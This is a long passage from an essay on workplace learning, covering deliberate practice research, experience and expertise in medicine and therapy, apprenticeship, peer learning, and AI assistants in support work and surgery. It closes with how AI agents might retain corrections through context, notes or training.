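Ordinary work rarely offers this kind of practice. Ericsson and colleagues compare a baseball game with batting practice. In a three-hour game, a batter may get 5 to 15 pitches, and one or two of them test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the batter can face several hundred. Mistakes at work also have serious consequences, so people tend to rely on methods they already trust. A claims processor who sees a difficult kind of dental claim once a month gets twelve attempts a year, all while working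 to a quota. A trainer could take twelve old claims of that kind from the files and have the processor work through them in a morning, checking each answer before starting the next.

The evidence that made the idea famous came from violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors nominated students who might become international soloists, and ten of them formed the "best" group. The researchers matched them by age and sex with ten "good" violinists from the same department and ten from the music education department, who would probably become teachers. All thirty violinists estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin, and then kept a diary for a week.

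By the age of 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. During the week in which they kept diaries, all three groups spent about 51 hours on music, but the two stronger groups practised alone for 24 of those hours and the future teachers for only 9. This difference is the study's best evidence that the kind of experience matters, not just the amount.

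The evidence that the best violinists had practised more than the good ones is weaker. Both groups practised equally long during the diary week, so the evidence comes entirely from their memories of childhood and their teens, which may not have been accurate. Even when estimating a current typical week, the students claimed about five hours more practice than they recorded in their diaries.

### The 10,000-hour rule

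By the age of 20, the best violinists had averaged a little over 10,000 hours of practice. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* (2008) turned this into a rule that anyone needs 10,000 hours to become an expert. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reject the rule. They point out that Gladwell never used the term "deliberate practice" and counted public performances and paid work towards the total. They also say that no evidence supports a magic number, and that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours. But Ericsson had himself encouraged the rule by co-writing a *Harvard Business Review* article that gave "10 years (or 10,000 h)" as the minimum for winning international competitions.

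People also vary widely around that number. In Gobet and Campitelli's study of a Buenos Aires chess club, the players who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. Ordinary work can't count toward the total, because then everyone who stayed in a full-time job for about six years would be an expert at it.

### How much practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants in total to find out how closely accumulated practice predicts performance. They later corrected their figures slightly, and the table gives the corrected ones from *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020). The last column converts each figure into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who has practised more performs better, assuming that practice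 and performance are both normally distributed.

| Field | Share of the variation in performance that practice explains | Chance that the person with more practice is better |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 24% | 66% |
| Music | 23% | 66% |
| Sport | 20% | 65% |
| Education | 5% | 57% |
| Professions | 1% | 53% |
| All fields | 14% | 62% |

The low figure for professions doesn't show that training employees is futile. It came from only seven results, covering 321 people, and it measures how much of the difference between people practice explains, not how much each person gains from practice. If every trainee at an insurer did the same exercises and doubled in speed, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though it caused all of their improvement. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training can produce massive improvements in an individual. They dispute Ericsson's further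 claim that differences in practice largely account for differences in how good people become.

In the original analysis, practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in predictable activities such as running, but 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. Practice also explained more of the variation when people recalled their hours in an interview (20%) than when they or a computer kept a log (5%). One possible reason is that successful performers remember practising more than they did, though the studies with logs may also have differed in other ways.

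Ericsson's main reply was that Macnamara and colleagues had mostly measured activities other than deliberate practice. They counted any structured activity intended to improve performance. Ericsson (2020) complained in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* that this definition included attending lectures and studying alone. Ericsson and Harwell removed the studies that failed their stricter criteria and found that practice explained 29% of the variation in performance in the remaining studies, or 61% after correcting for measurement error.

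The correction does most of the work here. Random errors in measuring practice or performance weaken the relationship between them, and the standard remedy is

corrected share = observed share / (reliability of practice measure × reliability of performance measure)

where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Going from 29% to 61% requires the two reliabilities to multiply to about 0.48. Hambrick and colleagues cite evidence, some of it from Ericsson's own papers, that estimates of practice have a reliability of about 0.8. The measures of performance would then need a reliability of only 0.6, which seems low for chess ratings or race times.

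Ericsson's complaint about lectures is fair, because listening to one involves neither repetition nor feedback. But the strict definition creates problems. In an earlier commentary, Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several he had written or used as evidence for deliberate practice. If deliberate practice covers only exercises that a qualified teacher sets for one student, hardly anyone has studied it in an ordinary job. Ericsson and Harwell call practice that people design for themselves "purposeful", and simply doing the job "naïve practice".

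*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know there were groups.

| Hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
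| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones, and most of them had practised less than the good group's average. Group membership explained 26% of the variation in practice, compared with 48% in the original study. The Cleveland students' estimates of how much they had practised in ways designed by a teacher predicted their level no better than the total time they had practised alone. With 13 people in each group, the study is too small to show that practice makes no difference at the top. In both studies, the least accomplished group had practised far less than the others. Practice may not explain all of that group's difference in skill, since children who learn quickly get more encouragement and have more reason to carry on.

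### More years, no better results

The violinists knew what they were trying to improve. Doctors and psychotherapists may work for decades without this kind of practice, and researchers have studied whether they get better anyway.

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 studies that compared physicians' knowledge or quality of care with their age or years in practice. In 32 of them, longer-serving physicians did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Thirteen studies found no relationship, and two found that performance rose at first and then fell. Only two found that experienced physicians did better on any measure without a later decline. Choudhry and colleagues counted the direction of the results but did not pool them, so the review gives no average effect size.

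These comparisons don't show that practising medicine makes doctors worse, because most were between older and younger physicians, who went to medical school at different times. An older physician may be as good as at graduation and still fall behind because the recommended treatments have changed. This explanation fits the evidence well, since many of the studies measured whether physicians followed current standards, for example on cancer screening. The authors also acknowledged that judgement and humanity might improve with age without showing up in such measures (American Medical News, 2005). Years in practice are also a crude measure of experience. Huckman and Pisano found that heart surgeons did better at hospitals where they had operated more often in the same year, which is different from having operated for longer.

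Researchers have to follow the same people over time to avoid comparing generations. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) did this in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, which covered 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, with an average of nearly five years of records per therapist and a maximum of 18. The patients improved about as much as patients in clinical trials. But as therapists gained experience, their patients improved very slightly less, even after adjusting for differences between patients. Some therapists did get better. Fewer patients also dropped out early as their therapists gained experience, so the therapists may have learned to keep patients without learning to help them more. A 2022 replication by Germer and colleagues largely found no relationship between experience and results, according to FORRT, which tracks replications.

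The decline is too small to worry a patient. The lack of improvement is more surprising, given how much windshield installers and telephone operators improved in their first months. Therapists might have learned most of their skills as trainees, before the records began. Some patients might also recover at much the same rate however skilled their therapist is.

Poor feedback is another likely cause. According to the Society of Clinical Psychology's summary of the study, therapists do not necessarily have any way of assessing their own decisions. A patient who stops coming may have recovered or given up, and nobody can tell how the same patient would have done with a different approach. A companion study by Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues (2016) supports this explanation. At an agency that routinely measured patients' progress, showed therapists their own results and encouraged them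 to practise, each therapist's results improved by about 0.03 standard deviations a year. This gain is small but would add up to something useful over a career. Without a comparison group, however, the agency could not show that feedback had caused it.

### When intuition deserves trust

Experienced people often feel sure of a judgement that they cannot explain. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people who decide well under pressure. They spent several years trying to identify where they disagreed about such judgements and found that they mostly agreed.

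In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the expert draws the answer from it. They conclude that people can acquire this skill only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next. People must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

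Firefighters largely meet both conditions. Burning buildings usually give some physical warning before they collapse, and a commander with more than a decade of experience has seen many of the signs. Klein and colleagues found that most commanders thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. The researchers had expected them to choose between two. However, even a very experienced commander may never have faced a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding. The evidence that commanders' intuitions are good is also weaker than one would like, because researchers in this field usually identify experts by asking the experts' colleagues.

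Weather forecasters predict the next day's temperature and rain every day and soon learn whether they were right. They are good at these forecasts but less good at forecasting hail. Hail is rarer, so they have fewer chances to learn its signs, and it may also be harder to predict.

Stock pickers get plenty of feedback too, but their work fails the first condition. If public information could reliably show that a share was about to rise, investors would already have bought the share and pushed up its price. Luck can easily hide this from stock pickers. If 1,000 of them each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about 31 would beat it five years in a row. Each would have five years of clear, regular feedback that seemed to confirm a skill they did not have.

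Skill in one part of a job does not guarantee skill in the rest. Kahneman and Klein think a financial analyst may judge well whether a company will do well but have no idea whether its shares are cheap. They cite a 1992 review by Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups.

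When the cues do exist, researchers can sometimes get experts to put them into words, so at least some tacit knowledge stays unwritten mainly because nobody has asked the right questions. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter questioned them about particular cases and drew up a list of signs. Some of these had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later project confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and used it to train new nurses.

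### Reviewing one's own work

Workers might learn more if they stop to think about what happened instead of only repeating the work. Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues tested this in *Learning by Thinking* (2014) with new employees in training at Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company. For ten days, one group spent the last 15 minutes of the day writing down the main lessons they had learned, while a control group kept working. The group that wrote scored about 23% higher on the final training test, despite practicing less. A third group wrote notes and then explained them to a colleague, and did about as well as those who only wrote.

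Fifteen minutes a day is little time for such a gain, but the gain was on a test of the course material. Writing the notes may have helped partly because it made workers review that material, and a high mark doesn't show that a worker will handle customers well a year later.

A debrief is a more structured kind of review, in which people go back over a specific event, such as a flight or an operation, and discuss what to do differently. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found an average benefit of 0.67 standard deviations. People often quote this as a 25% improvement, which seems to refer to rank, because an effect of that size lifts an average performer from the 50th to about the 75th percentile. Using Bishop's estimate of how much output varies among factory operatives, it would mean about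 9% more output for them. The average benefit of debriefs is still larger than the average effect of feedback that Kluger and DeNisi found, perhaps because a debrief keeps attention on the task and ends with something to try next time. The comparison is loose, though, because the two analyses cover different kinds of study.

Debriefs also bring in facts and other people's views, which private reflection may lack. This matters because professionals are poor judges of their own work. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in a review for the medical journal *JAMA*, found 20 comparisons of physicians' self-ratings with an outside measure of their competence. In 13 of them, the self-ratings had little or no relationship to the outside measure, or an inverse one. The least skilled physicians and the most confident ones tended to rate themselves least accurately.

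Feeling certain does not help much either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, not on how good it is. A physician who reflects alone on a consistent but outdated way of treating patients may therefore become more convinced of it. Robert Fletcher, who co-wrote the review of physicians' experience, told American Medical News how easy it is for an older doctor to "feel like you're doing the right thing", particularly when patients appreciate the doctor's confidence.

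### Learning from weak or misleading results

These limits come from the information a job provides, so they apply to machines as well as people. An AI agent that processes a million insurance claims but finds out only whether each payment went through learns nothing about whether the insurer should have paid.

Machines do have an advantage where the cues are valid but weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of a formula or other mechanical procedure. The procedure was more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. Statistical methods can detect faint patterns that people miss, and they are consistent, whereas an expert may judge the same case differently on another day. Even so, the procedures were often wrong, and consistency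 would not have helped them if the cues had contained no information.

Misleading results are more dangerous than weak ones because they can make a learner steadily more confident in a mistake. Kahneman and Klein call settings that produce such results "wicked environments", a term they borrow from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing between patients, which spread the disease, and many of them did develop typhoid.

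Suppose the hospital had trained a model on the ward's records. The model would have learned that the physician's suspicions predicted typhoid very well, and its forecasts would have stayed accurate as long as the physician kept touching tongues. More records would have strengthened the pattern. The model would have passed any test that used data from the same ward, and if the hospital had relied on it, it might have sent the physician to examine even more patients.

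Less dramatic versions of this problem are common in offices. An insurer that investigates only claims from clinics it already distrusts will find fraud only there, and a model trained on the results will recommend investigating the same clinics. A lender finds out whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but never whether those it rejected would have. In each case, the learner needs results that its usual way of working doesn't produce. The insurer could investigate a few claims at random, and the physician could have made predictions without touching the patients.

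## Apprenticeship and learning from colleagues

When the results of a job arrive late or are misleading, a newcomer can still learn from a colleague who has handled many more cases. Apprenticeship is the oldest way to arrange this. The apprentice watches an expert, does a small part of the real work, then takes on larger parts while the expert corrects mistakes, and finally takes responsibility for the work as the expert gives less help.

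### How apprentices get into the work

Surgeons learn this way during residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school, and sum up the method as "see one, do one, teach one". *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a prostate operation by a senior resident, Kristen. She leads the delicate cutting around the nerves while the attending surgeon supervises and works alongside her, backing away when the work goes smoothly. Kristen then closes the wound with a junior resident looking over her shoulder, and lets him sew the last stitches. In under two hours, the junior resident has watched an operation and done a small part of it, and Kristen has operated under correction, taken charge and begun to teach.

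The order of the tasks is part of the teaching. Jean Lave, an anthropologist, and Etienne Wenger, who had studied the claims office, compared learners in five settings in *Situated Learning* (1991). Tailors' apprentices in Liberia learned to make a garment roughly backwards, starting with buttons and hems, then sewing the pieces together, and only later cutting the cloth. A crooked hem takes a few minutes to fix, whereas a wrong cut ruins the material. By the time apprentices started cutting, they had also handled many finished garments and knew what each piece was for.

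Lave and Wenger called this gradual entry "legitimate peripheral participation", meaning that newcomers have a recognised place in the real work but start at its edge. They thought access to the work mattered more than explicit teaching. Their example of failure was the training of butchers in American supermarkets, where some apprentices spent their time wrapping meat where they couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting it. Lave and Wenger relied on descriptions of a few trades and did not measure how skilled the apprentices became, so their book can't show how much more apprentices would have learned with better access.

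A learner can watch a tailor use scissors but can't see a claims processor decide that an injury report looks wrong. In *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, Collins, Brown and Newman (1989) proposed a way to teach such invisible skills, mainly for reading, writing and mathematics at school. In *modelling*, the expert does the task while thinking aloud. In *coaching*, the learner does it while the expert watches, hints and corrects. In *fading*, the expert gradually gives less help as the learner improves. The claims trainees Wenger studied had plenty of coaching in class, but much of it ended when they moved to their desks.

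### What experts can put into words

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that experts can't write down everything they know, because "we can know more than we can tell". This would explain why apprentices spend years beside experts instead of just reading what they have written.

Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall stays up by steering in the direction of the fall. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must vary with the inverse square of the speed, so a cyclist going half as fast has to steer a curve four times as tight. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't keep anyone upright, but a machine that could measure its own lean and calculate fast enough could use it. A rider's sense of balance is hard to put into words, and each person has to build it by riding.

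Other knowledge stays unspoken because nobody has found the right way to ask. Polanyi noted that people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how, but that a witness can convey much of this knowledge by choosing from a police collection of noses, mouths and other features. Similarly, the nurses who could sense infections in newborn babies couldn't explain how they did it until researchers questioned them.

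An employer could find out how much of its experts' knowledge is of this second sort by asking them to explain what they do and testing whether their colleagues improve.

### Advice between salespeople

Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in summer 2017 (*Workplace Knowledge Flows*, 2020), at a company whose agents sell television, phone and internet services to people who call in. Software assigned calls at random within each division, so an agent's results did not depend on getting the best customers. Even so, an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th.

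For four weeks, each of 653 agents in two offices had a randomly chosen partner, and the company displayed every pair's joint results. Sandvik and colleagues then randomly assigned the sales managers, along with their agents, to four groups. Agents in the meetings group filled in a worksheet about their difficult calls, discussed them with their partner and wrote down the partner's advice. Those who handed in the worksheet could continue the conversation over a free lunch. In the prize group, pairs competed for weekly prizes worth about $50 by trying to raise their joint revenue per call.

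| Group | Agents | Revenue per call during the four weeks | Twenty weeks after the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 158 | 24% higher | 18–21% higher |
| Prizes | 135 | 13% higher | No detectable difference |
| Meetings and prizes | 174 | Similar to meetings alone | 18–21% higher |
| Partner only | 186 | Comparison group | Comparison group |

A second comparison group, 83 agents in a distant office who didn't know about the experiment, gave similar results. The abstract of the published article, *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Saouma, Stanton and colleagues, 2020), gives a more cautious figure for the gain from meetings of over 15%, lasting at least 20 weeks. Either gain is large for a few conversations. A 24% gain would move an agent about halfway from the 25th percentile to the 75th.

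The prizes probably made people try harder for a month, while the meetings taught them something. Agents gained more when their partner was a strong seller. They might have learned by reflecting on their own calls, as the trainees at Wipro did, but this would not explain why the partner's skill mattered. Weak sellers with strong partners gained most, and the strong partners' own sales held steady. Only 12 to 14 managers led each group, so a few unusually good managers could have influenced the results more than the number of agents suggests.

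Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained specific advice, such as what to say when offering a bundle of products or how to handle a customer's credit check. The rest had only encouragement, like "stay positive". Agents who wrote down specific advice made the largest lasting gains. Evidently, much of what the best sellers knew had never reached their colleagues because nobody had asked. The worksheets can't have captured everything, since an agent told to offer discounts selectively still has to judge which callers need one.

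The agents already knew who the best sellers were and believed that getting help from them would raise their own pay. One said an "intimidation factor" had stopped her from asking. Rewarding both partners added little once agents had a reason to talk, though sales team leaders had expected the prizes to get people sharing. Wenger had partly blamed the claims trainees' isolation on neighbours who got no credit for helping. In the call centre, at least, the reluctance came mostly from the agents who needed help.

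Workers also learn from colleagues without any meeting. Chan, Li and Pierce (2014), in *Learning from Peers*, studied the cosmetics counters of one of China's largest department stores and concluded that salespeople learned more from their peers than from their own practice. New staff who worked alongside strong sellers improved considerably faster over the long term. Managers rotated staff through three overlapping six-hour shifts for fairness, so a newcomer had roughly the same chance as anyone else of working next to a good seller. Chan, Li and Pierce (2015), in *Peer-Based Learning and its Implications for the Real Estate Market*, add that newcomers also learned from sellers at rival counters, though less than from those at their own. Rivals had no reason to teach them, so they must have learned by watching.

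Staff on team pay put more effort into teaching each other, while those on individual pay learned more from their rivals. The comparison between learning from peers and learning from practice depends on a statistical model of how a seller's ability changes each week, so it is less reliable than the result of a randomised trial. It may also be specific to selling, where a newcomer can see and hear the whole sale.

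Direct help also works in teaching, a less visible job. In *Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work*, Papay, Taylor and colleagues paired weak teachers with strong ones in the same school and asked each pair to work on skills that the weaker teacher's last evaluation had marked as poor. This raised the scores of the weaker teachers' pupils by 0.12 standard deviations.

### An AI assistant trained on past conversations

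The call centre had to persuade people to ask the experts. Another approach is to train a model on records of what the experts did. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large seller of business software. Mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, the company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies and relevant documents during each chat. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that is far weaker than current ones.

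The assistant's developers had trained it on past conversations labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. Nobody had to write rules for when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer, because training could find patterns in what successful agents had typed.

Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average with the assistant, and less skilled and newer agents resolved about 30% more. New agents without it started at about 1.8 problems an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. New agents who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 an hour after five months.

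These learning curves compare different people, and managers chose who got the assistant. The agents they chose had already been solving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The 15% figure is more reliable because it comes from comparing agents with their own earlier results. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results. Departures could also distort the curves, as they did at Safelite, but probably in the other direction. New agents with the assistant were less likely to quit, so if the weakest agents tend to leave, the group without it would have lost more of them and looked better than it was.

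To find out whether agents had learned anything or were faster only because they were copying the suggestions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at periods when the software broke down. Agents still finished chats faster than they had before using it, and the improvement was larger for those with several months of exposure. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely kept their speed during breakdowns, while those who had mostly ignored them did not.

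This evidence is encouraging but rough. The estimated time saving was 15 to 25% during breakdowns and only 10 to 15% when the assistant was working. Agents are unlikely to be faster without the tool, so the chats during breakdowns may have been easier. The data for those hours also included only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

Still, the study is good evidence that a model can pick up some tacit practice from records, even when the experts have never explained it. Support chats suit this method unusually well because almost everything an agent does for the customer is in the text, and the company knows how each conversation ended. To capture a surgeon's or a manager's skill this way, a company would first have to record much more of what they do. The records also have to contain enough similar cases. The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare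 problems, which individual agents seldom saw but the training data covered. It made no suggestions on topics with too little data.

A later experiment suggests that part of what such assistants pass on is a manner of dealing with customers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,940 support agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba randomly gave about half of them an assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster and got slightly better ratings, but their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. At the software company, too, the share of problems solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change.

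In both companies, the weaker agents gained most and the best agents' quality fell. At Alibaba, where agents handle several chats at once, the best fifth of agents took longer to return to each customer when they used the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that top agents at the software company accepted adequate suggestions instead of working out better answers. This could eventually harm the assistant, since these agents' chats were its best training material, though the researchers found no sign of this during the study. One manager they interviewed said that some contact centres already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

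### When the expert no longer needs the apprentice

The support agents kept doing their work while they used the assistant, but surgical residents lost much of theirs when hospitals introduced robots. *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) draws on more than two years of research, including observation of hundreds of operations at five hospitals and interviews at 13 more. The robot was the da Vinci, which has four arms that a surgeon controls from a console about 15 feet from the patient.

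In open surgery, the senior surgeon can't do most of the work without a resident's hands in the patient, so residents get practice while providing useful labour. In robotic surgery, the surgeon can do almost the whole operation alone. Residents either stood at the bedside, clearing smoke and fluid, or sat at a second console and watched. The surgeons knew that residents needed practice, but also that they would be slower and make more mistakes. In Beane's example, a resident named Kristen would be lucky to operate for 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic procedure.

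Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice". Other researchers have found low participation too, though not always that low. In *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, senior residents did 15% of the operation by one measure and 23% by another. Of 75 residents surveyed for *Need for formalized robotic training and curriculum in obstetrics and gynecology residency*, 93% could use the console, but 60% had never done half or more of a robotic operation. Some were in their first years of residency, when they would not lead much open surgery either.

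The practice that residents did get was also worse. In open surgery, a surgeon can correct a resident by guiding or taking over one movement while the resident keeps working. At the console, the surgeon could take control away completely with a tap on a screen, in front of everyone. One resident compared this to being "a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". Help that comes all at once or not at all is hard to reduce gradually. Public embarrassment also, in Kluger and DeNisi's terms, directs attention to the self instead of the task.

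Only a minority of trainees became good at robotic surgery. *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane's full paper on the research, describes how they did it. They specialised early at the expense of general training, rehearsed on simulators and with recorded operations, and found chances to operate with little supervision. Some urology residents went to departments whose senior surgeons knew less about the robot and were therefore more willing to let them use it. Surgeons gave more console time to residents who could already operate well, which left less for the others. Yet all of them could legally perform robotic surgery when they finished training. A senior surgeon told Beane that graduates of top programmes had only watched robotic surgery, which wasn't enough to make them able to do it.

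Beane did not measure how these surgeons' patients fared, and training may have improved since. The robot also had no intelligence of its own. But the cause was that experts could work without help, and software can have the same effect. Beane reports a study by Callen Anthony of an investment bank where junior analysts had once helped senior partners value companies. After the bank adopted software for this, the juniors only collected its raw reports and handed them to the partners. The partners saved the time it took to explain the work, and the juniors stopped learning how to value companies.

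### Models of lost knowledge

Economists have begun to model what happens if many employers make the same choice. In Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, novices do routine work for experts, accept lower pay in return, and pick up the experts' tacit knowledge. Novices whose tasks go to machines meet fewer experts and learn less. The resulting loss in long-run annual growth per person, in percentage points, is

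Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is growth before automation, a is the share of novices' tasks that machines take over, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, θ measures how widely experts differ in that knowledge, and T is the number of years a person spends in each stage, first as a novice and then as an expert. Ide sets g at 2%, x at 65%, θ at 0.5 and T at 20. If machines take over 30% of novices' tasks, output per person grows by 39% every 20 years instead of 49%, which lowers annual growth by about 0.35 percentage points. If they take over 5%, annual growth falls by about 0.05 points.

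Ide does not offer these numbers as a forecast. They are based on the assumption that every entry-level task teaches something, which is doubtful for a junior analyst who copies figures between spreadsheets. They also leave out any new ideas that AI contributes, which is a serious omission when estimating long-run growth. In this model, an AI assistant that supplies expert knowledge could make up part of the loss, but it could also give novices less reason to learn the work themselves.

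Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, reach a less one-sided result by letting firms create new tasks as well as automate old ones. Workers learn at the rate

φ = δ(f − τ)

where f is the range of tasks the firm carries out, τ is the part that machines do, and δ is the speed of learning. Suppose a firm has 100 kinds of task and machines do 20. If better technology raises these numbers to 130 and 40, people have 90 kinds of task to learn from instead of 80, and they learn faster. If it raises them to 110 and 40, people have only 70. In the full model, moderately productive technology mostly expands learning and very productive technology mostly removes it.

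Both models imply that firms can automate more than is best for society. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, this is because workers can take what they learn to another firm in the same industry, so their employer does not count the full value of teaching them. In Ide's, it is because novices have no savings to pay for training. Neither model is evidence that this is happening. Ide cites a finding that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 13% relative to other workers, but the fall could have other causes, and the figure does not measure what anyone learned.

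If fewer people become experts, fewer will be able to notice and correct an AI system's mistakes. A few experts might be enough where mistakes are easy to spot or other software can reliably check the work. At the investment bank, mistakes were hard to spot. One group there ignored the new division of labour, and its junior analysts kept working through valuations with the senior partners. This was slower and introduced some errors, but the group discovered that the bank's software packages, which everyone had treated as interchangeable, sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

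## Which human ways of learning AI systems have, lack or could copy

Suppose a company that publishes long interviews uses an AI agent to cut short clips from them. The agent's first clip starts with the guest's answer, so viewers can't tell what the guest is talking about. The editor writes, "keep the question in the clip". A human assistant would probably need to be told only once, and would soon work out that a rambling two-minute question needs trimming. An AI system could store the correction in its context window, in a saved note or in its weights.

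### Where the correction can go

The correction in the context window affects every later clip in the session. If the window also contains the editor's own version of the clip, the model may pick up things the editor didn't mention, such as how much silence to leave before the answer.

*Continual Learning Exam* gives the update rule (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ). Here the experience e consists of the rejected clip, the editor's sentence and the approved version. It can change the weights θ, the stored state s, both or neither.

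| What the system does with the correction | State afterwards | Next week's session |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it in the context window | (θₙ, sₙ) | Drops the question again |
| Saves a note | (θₙ, sₙ₊₁) | Keeps the question if the program supplies the note |
| Trains on it | (θₙ₊₁, sₙ) | Tends to keep the question without a reminder |
| Does both | (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) | Tends to keep the question, and people can read the rule |

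### Notes and long contexts

Products such as Claude Cowork and Codex have preset procedures for storing memories and skills, according to *Continual Learning Exam*, and the agent can choose what to keep within those procedures. It is harder than it looks to word a note so that it is still clear in a later session. "Keep the question in the clip" is clear to someone who has just watched the clip, but for use next month the note should also include whose rule it is, which programmes it covers and whether the agent may shorten a long question.

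The program then has to supply the note at the right time. If there are only a few notes, it can put them all into the context window at the start of every session. If there are thousands, it has to search. A search for matching words will find the note when the editor asks for a clip, but may miss it when the editor asks for "a 40-second short". A search by meaning, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, would probably find it, but might also return several irrelevant notes. The program could also store the whole case, with the rejected clip beside the approved one, and retrieve it when a similar interview arrives. This keeps details that a one-line rule leaves out, but takes up more of the context window.

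In a long session, the summaries that replace older text can also leave out the lesson. For example, the summary "revised the clip after feedback" records the revision but not what there was to learn from the feedback.

Notes may well be enough for most purposes once models get better at writing and using them. An agent with a window of a million tokens (fragments of text about the length of a short word) could reserve half for the current job and use the other half for things it should always remember. If it added 1,000 tokens of these a day, that half would take 500 days to fill. Longer documentation can stay in files that the agent opens when needed. Developers also release new models every few months. A new model could read its predecessor's notes on the first day and rewrite them more concisely, whereas a company that had changed the old model's weights would have to repeat the training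 on the new one.

Developers could also train models to take notes. They could have a model finish a task and write notes, give the notes to a new session with a related task, and reward the model based on how well it does the second task. Including some unrelated tasks would discourage the model from applying the clip rule to a full-length transcript.

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that an ever-growing context is too expensive a way to learn. Patel's example is Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, trained on 15 trillion tokens. For every token in the context window, it stores 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, known as the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. The storage per token is

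In training: (70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) = 0.075 bits

In context: 320 × 1,024 × 8 = 2.6 million bits

The second number is about 35 million times the first, as Patel says. The editor's six-word sentence takes up almost two megabytes in the context window, while six words of training text correspond to less than half a bit of the weights.

The ratio compares storage space, which is a poor guide to how much the model has learned. Much of the cache may be redundant, while the weights mainly keep what helps predict a lot of other text. Llama 3 is also an old model, and Patel mentions newer designs that compress the cache or use only parts of it. Even so, at 320 kilobytes a token, a context of about 430,000 tokens needs as much memory as all the model's weights. All the sessions on a server can share one copy of the weights, but each normally needs its own cache for the text it has read.

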